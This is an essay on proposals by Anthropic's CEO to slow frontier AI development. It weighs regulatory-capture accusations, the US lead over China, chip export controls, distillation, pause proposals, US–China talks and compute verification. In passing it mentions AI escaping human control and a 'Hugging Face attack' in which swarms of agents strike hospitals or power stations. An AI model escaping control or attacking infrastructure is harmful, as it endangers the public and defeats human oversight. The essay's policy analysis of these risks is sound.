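Many critics think that Anthropic is asking for rules that would help it beat its competitors. In October 2025, long before the pacing debate, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Chamath Palihapitiya made a version of the same charge when he complained that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

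Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf writes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way. Anthropic already does much of the testing that it wants the government to require of everyone. In September, Karpf said Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

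Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, since a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus invites lawsuits. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was still under pressure to grow, as it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

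Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), suggests a more mundane explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, which is that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on R&D, so slower training could improve its profits just as it has to impress shareholders. The quarterly accounts it must now publish as a public company offer a rough check. If R&D spending falls during a slowdown and the savings go to profit, Albergotti's explanation will look more plausible than Amodei's.

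Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed income, or much of its lead over competitors, for its mission. The six-week delay is a recent example, if the company really could have started training in November. Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". Thresholds address the concern about small companies, which could not afford a team of resident evaluators, but they don't help a large company trying to catch up with Anthropic.

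A leading company has an interest in everyone slowing down equally, because it stays ahead. That makes it easier to believe Anthropic would honor a joint slowdown, but it also gives the companies behind it a good reason to refuse. A shared capability ceiling would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, so if Anthropic agreed to a strict ceiling while it was ahead, its critics would find it hard to attribute that to self-interest.

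## Slowing down when China may not

A US law could hold every American company to the same speed, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal. He argues that American companies should slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows. He also wants the US government to protect that lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China, and to seek agreements with China where it can verify compliance.

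Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's reasons for that limit. Amodei writes that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and run the alignment risks that US companies are "carefully preventing". Even if nothing goes wrong, he writes, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI. He also finds "carefully preventing" a strange description of American companies after the summer's incidents.

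Amodei had made a similar calculation in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he imagined that the US was two years ahead and suggested spending six months of that lead on safety. Estimates from late 2026 put the lead at well under a year.

### How far ahead the United States is

The strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese and the strongest proprietary ones are American, so most estimates compare those two groups. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap at about four months using Epoch AI's capabilities index and 4.4 months using METR's task lengths.

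Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on copying might widen the gap, leaving Chinese models as much as nine months behind. But Mozilla found that the length of tasks downloadable models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both trends had continued, the downloadable models would have caught up in about 11 months. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months for the best public models, suggests that the leaders have since sped up.

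China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure and a three-month gap can both be right, because three months of progress on METR's current trend lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 78% but might barely change its score on an easier test.

These comparisons all use public models. The gap between the models that companies use internally matters more for pacing, because those models help build the next generation. Suppose American companies use a new model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies use theirs for one. A public gap of three months would then mean an internal lead of six months. The Axios report on unreleased models suggests that the American ones are far ahead of anything public, but outsiders don't know what Chinese labs are holding back. If American companies pace by delaying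 releases, China will seem to catch up even if nothing changes inside the labs.

### What a slowdown would use up

If American companies lead by *L* months and lose *d* months of progress in a slowdown, their remaining lead is *L* − *d* months. This assumes that Chinese labs keep improving as fast as American ones would have without the slowdown. The table applies this formula to the delays estimated earlier and assumes that every US frontier company takes part. A negative number means China would be ahead.

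| Slowdown | Cost in months | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 4-month lead | Left of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | 12 | −9 | −8 | −3 |
| Two years, the most Amodei hopes for | 24 | −21 | −20 | −15 |

Every estimate of the US lead is long enough to cover the waiting periods, but none is long enough to cover the "extra year or two." Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need without sacrificing the US lead. That can be true only if the US lead in unreleased models is much longer than its lead in public ones, or if China slows down too. In a December 6 post, he described the extra year or two as the result of a global pause, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only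 pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

China would not have to slow down as much as the United States for American companies to keep their lead. If American companies halved their rate of progress for two years, they would make 12 months less progress than normal. If they started four months ahead, they would stay ahead as long as Chinese labs progressed at less than two-thirds of the normal American rate. If they started nine months ahead, that limit would rise to seven-eighths.

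Copying complicates the question of whether to slow down. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

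If the official is right, a slowdown would shrink the US lead by less than the table suggests, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to copy. If half of their progress depends on American models, a slowdown that delays American companies by three months would delay Chinese labs by a month and a half. A four-month US lead would then shrink to two and a half months instead of one. *America First*, a Substack essay, makes this argument but admits that it is speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of US models.

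Amodei also wants to stop unauthorized distillation. Doing so would lengthen the American lead but weaken this effect, because Chinese labs that no longer copied American models would not slow down when American companies did.

Theft would be much worse than distillation, because a thief who copied the weights of the best American model would eliminate its lead immediately.

### Keeping advanced chips out of China

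Since October 2022, US companies have needed a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and falling further behind, largely because of export controls. A Tencent cloud executive called the shortage of chips and computing power the company's "most severe problem" in 2025, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Speaking for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within US control that could let China close the gap.

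The same arithmetic shows why Amodei treats chip controls as part of pacing. If looser controls let Chinese labs improve 25% faster, they would gain three months in a year, erasing the lead Raschka measured even if no American company slowed down. Tighter controls that slowed Chinese labs by 25% would give American companies three more months to spend on safety. In January 2026, Amodei compared the US decision to allow exports of advanced chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

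However, a shortage of chips also pushes Chinese labs to find ways to use fewer of them. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the labs had turned to better algorithms and engineering, and that China was trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home. Critics of strict controls argue that such efforts could eventually produce technology better than America's. They would rather sell American chips and software everywhere and make them the global standard, as CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains. The critics may be right over a decade, but a slowdown of a year or two depends more on the short-term effect. The evidence from Chinese companies themselves is that the controls hurt them.

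The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. In Castillo and Chan's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the US wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. The US could, for example, offer chips in return for inspections. But Amodei wants to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which would require China to accept limits without getting what it most obviously wants.

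### Race, pace or pause first

Trump argues that the United States shouldn't slow down at all. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a pause because restrictions would give China an edge. The short lead makes this argument stronger, because a country only three months ahead has little room to slow down without losing its lead. If AI is about to automate AI research, an advantage of a few months could also grow until the other side can never catch up.

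But this argument assumes that the winner can control what it has built. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds the same assumption in Amodei's essay. The essay warns that AI could escape human control, but treats AI as an obedient tool of governments when it discusses China. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he wants people to explain which abilities the lead is in, and how a better model would produce military domination when drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers.

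A bigger American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Trump's. Lifland and his colleagues point out that the US lead is "nowhere near" as long as the many years of slowdown they think are needed, so using up the lead to slow down can't be enough. They want the US to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would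 resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US looked for ways to slow China down.

This plan gives negotiators very little time. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a complete pause would use up a four-month lead in four months. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty, and they had decades of practice. The US could resume after two months with half its lead intact, but China would know the deadline and could wait it out.

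There is a precedent for pausing while countries negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they discussed a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 without an agreement, and the US followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. So a failed pause doesn't have to ruin the chances of a treaty. But governments could detect most large nuclear tests from far away, and they can't detect AI research that way.

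Amodei opposes a pause by Anthropic or the US alone, but in his December 6 post he said "we should do it" if a pause were truly global and verifiable and included China. He thought the chances were very low, especially of keeping it going for long, but said "we should try". He had called pausing undesirable six days earlier, so this was a concession, although a pause that included China would remove his worry about authoritarian states building AI first. He and Lifland still disagree about whether the US should stop before China agrees to.

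The post also described an outcome Amodei considers more realistic, in which the world slows down without agreeing to pause. Democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain China through security measures, chip controls and limits on distillation, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) also reports. China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party, according to AsiaOne. That last part is a guess, because a party afraid of losing control might instead keep building its strongest models and restrict only what the public can use.

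### What China says about slowing down

Chinese officials' first reactions were hostile. Two days after the September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, full of provisions to contain China. But Castillo and Chan also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing has objected more clearly to Amodei's chip controls than to caution about AI.

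It was more diplomatic in December. When reporters asked about Amodei's support for a global pause, the ministry's Mao Ning called for a governance framework based on broad consensus and for prompt measures to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to The News International. Mao neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

A more detailed Chinese analysis came from Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published in June. It is skeptical of Anthropic's motives, because the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days before raising the idea of a pause and released new models five days after. It also gives three practical reasons to doubt that a global pause would work:

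- Developers can train AI secretly in private data centers, and outsiders can hardly detect new algorithms.
- Models could go through several generations while governments negotiate.
- Thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no agreement could cover everyone.

The first two are serious problems for any agreement. The third is less serious for frontier models, because hardly any of those groups can afford to train one. They could still discover methods that help someone who can.

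### What governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September. Before the US–China talks on AI that month, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to share their concerns about losing control of AI and explicitly discuss how to moderate the speed of its development. The US then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei applauded the channel, which he calls a hotline in his November essay.

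A hotline could be very useful if something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border. If a swarm of agents were attacking a country's hospitals or power stations, its government would want to know quickly whether the other government had ordered the attack. But this hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, just as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit how many missiles they built.

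The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Even if both sides keep it, the agreement does not limit how quickly companies improve AI.

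Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is promoting a global system for regulating AI safety and hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to reach a deal, according to a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). Amodei supports the effort. The G20 includes both the US and China, so Britain could raise the subject with both. But G20 declarations are not legally binding and normally need every member's consent, so either country could keep a limit on the pace of AI development out of the text.

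None of these steps limits the pace of AI development in either country.

### What countries could check

Chips are the easiest part of an agreement to verify. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could require those companies to report their sales, and inspectors could then count the chips in each data center. Large data centers are also hard to hide from satellites because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity.

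A large training run needs enough hardware to leave such traces. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at the speed assumed earlier. With cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly 45 megawatts, or as much electricity as 37,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, and a developer could spread the run over several sites, but it would still be a large operation.

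From outside, though, a data center that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the computers or their records. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of training to check what the developer had reported.

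Countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But they were counting large objects as they left a factory. Fudan University notes that Anthropic cited this treaty to argue that verification was feasible for AI, while conceding that it would be harder.

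Research would be the hardest part to check. Scientists can test a better training method on a small number of chips and send the result to a colleague in one message. Checking a waiting period or a cap on AI R&D would also require knowing who used a model and what for, which is difficult to establish even for evaluators working inside the company. Neither China nor the US is likely to give the other's inspectors that kind of access, especially at companies that do military work. Fudan University points out that eight American technology companies agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

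An agreement could still work with imperfect checks if they exposed cheating before the cheater caught up. Suppose the US is four months ahead, both countries agree to halve their speed, and Chinese labs secretly return to full speed. The labs would gain half a month on the US every month, so they would need eight months to catch up. If both countries had agreed to stop completely, the Chinese labs would need only four. An inspection after three months would find the US still two and a half months ahead under the slowdown, but only one month ahead under the pause. A slowdown therefore leaves more time to detect cheating when inspections are late or inconclusive.
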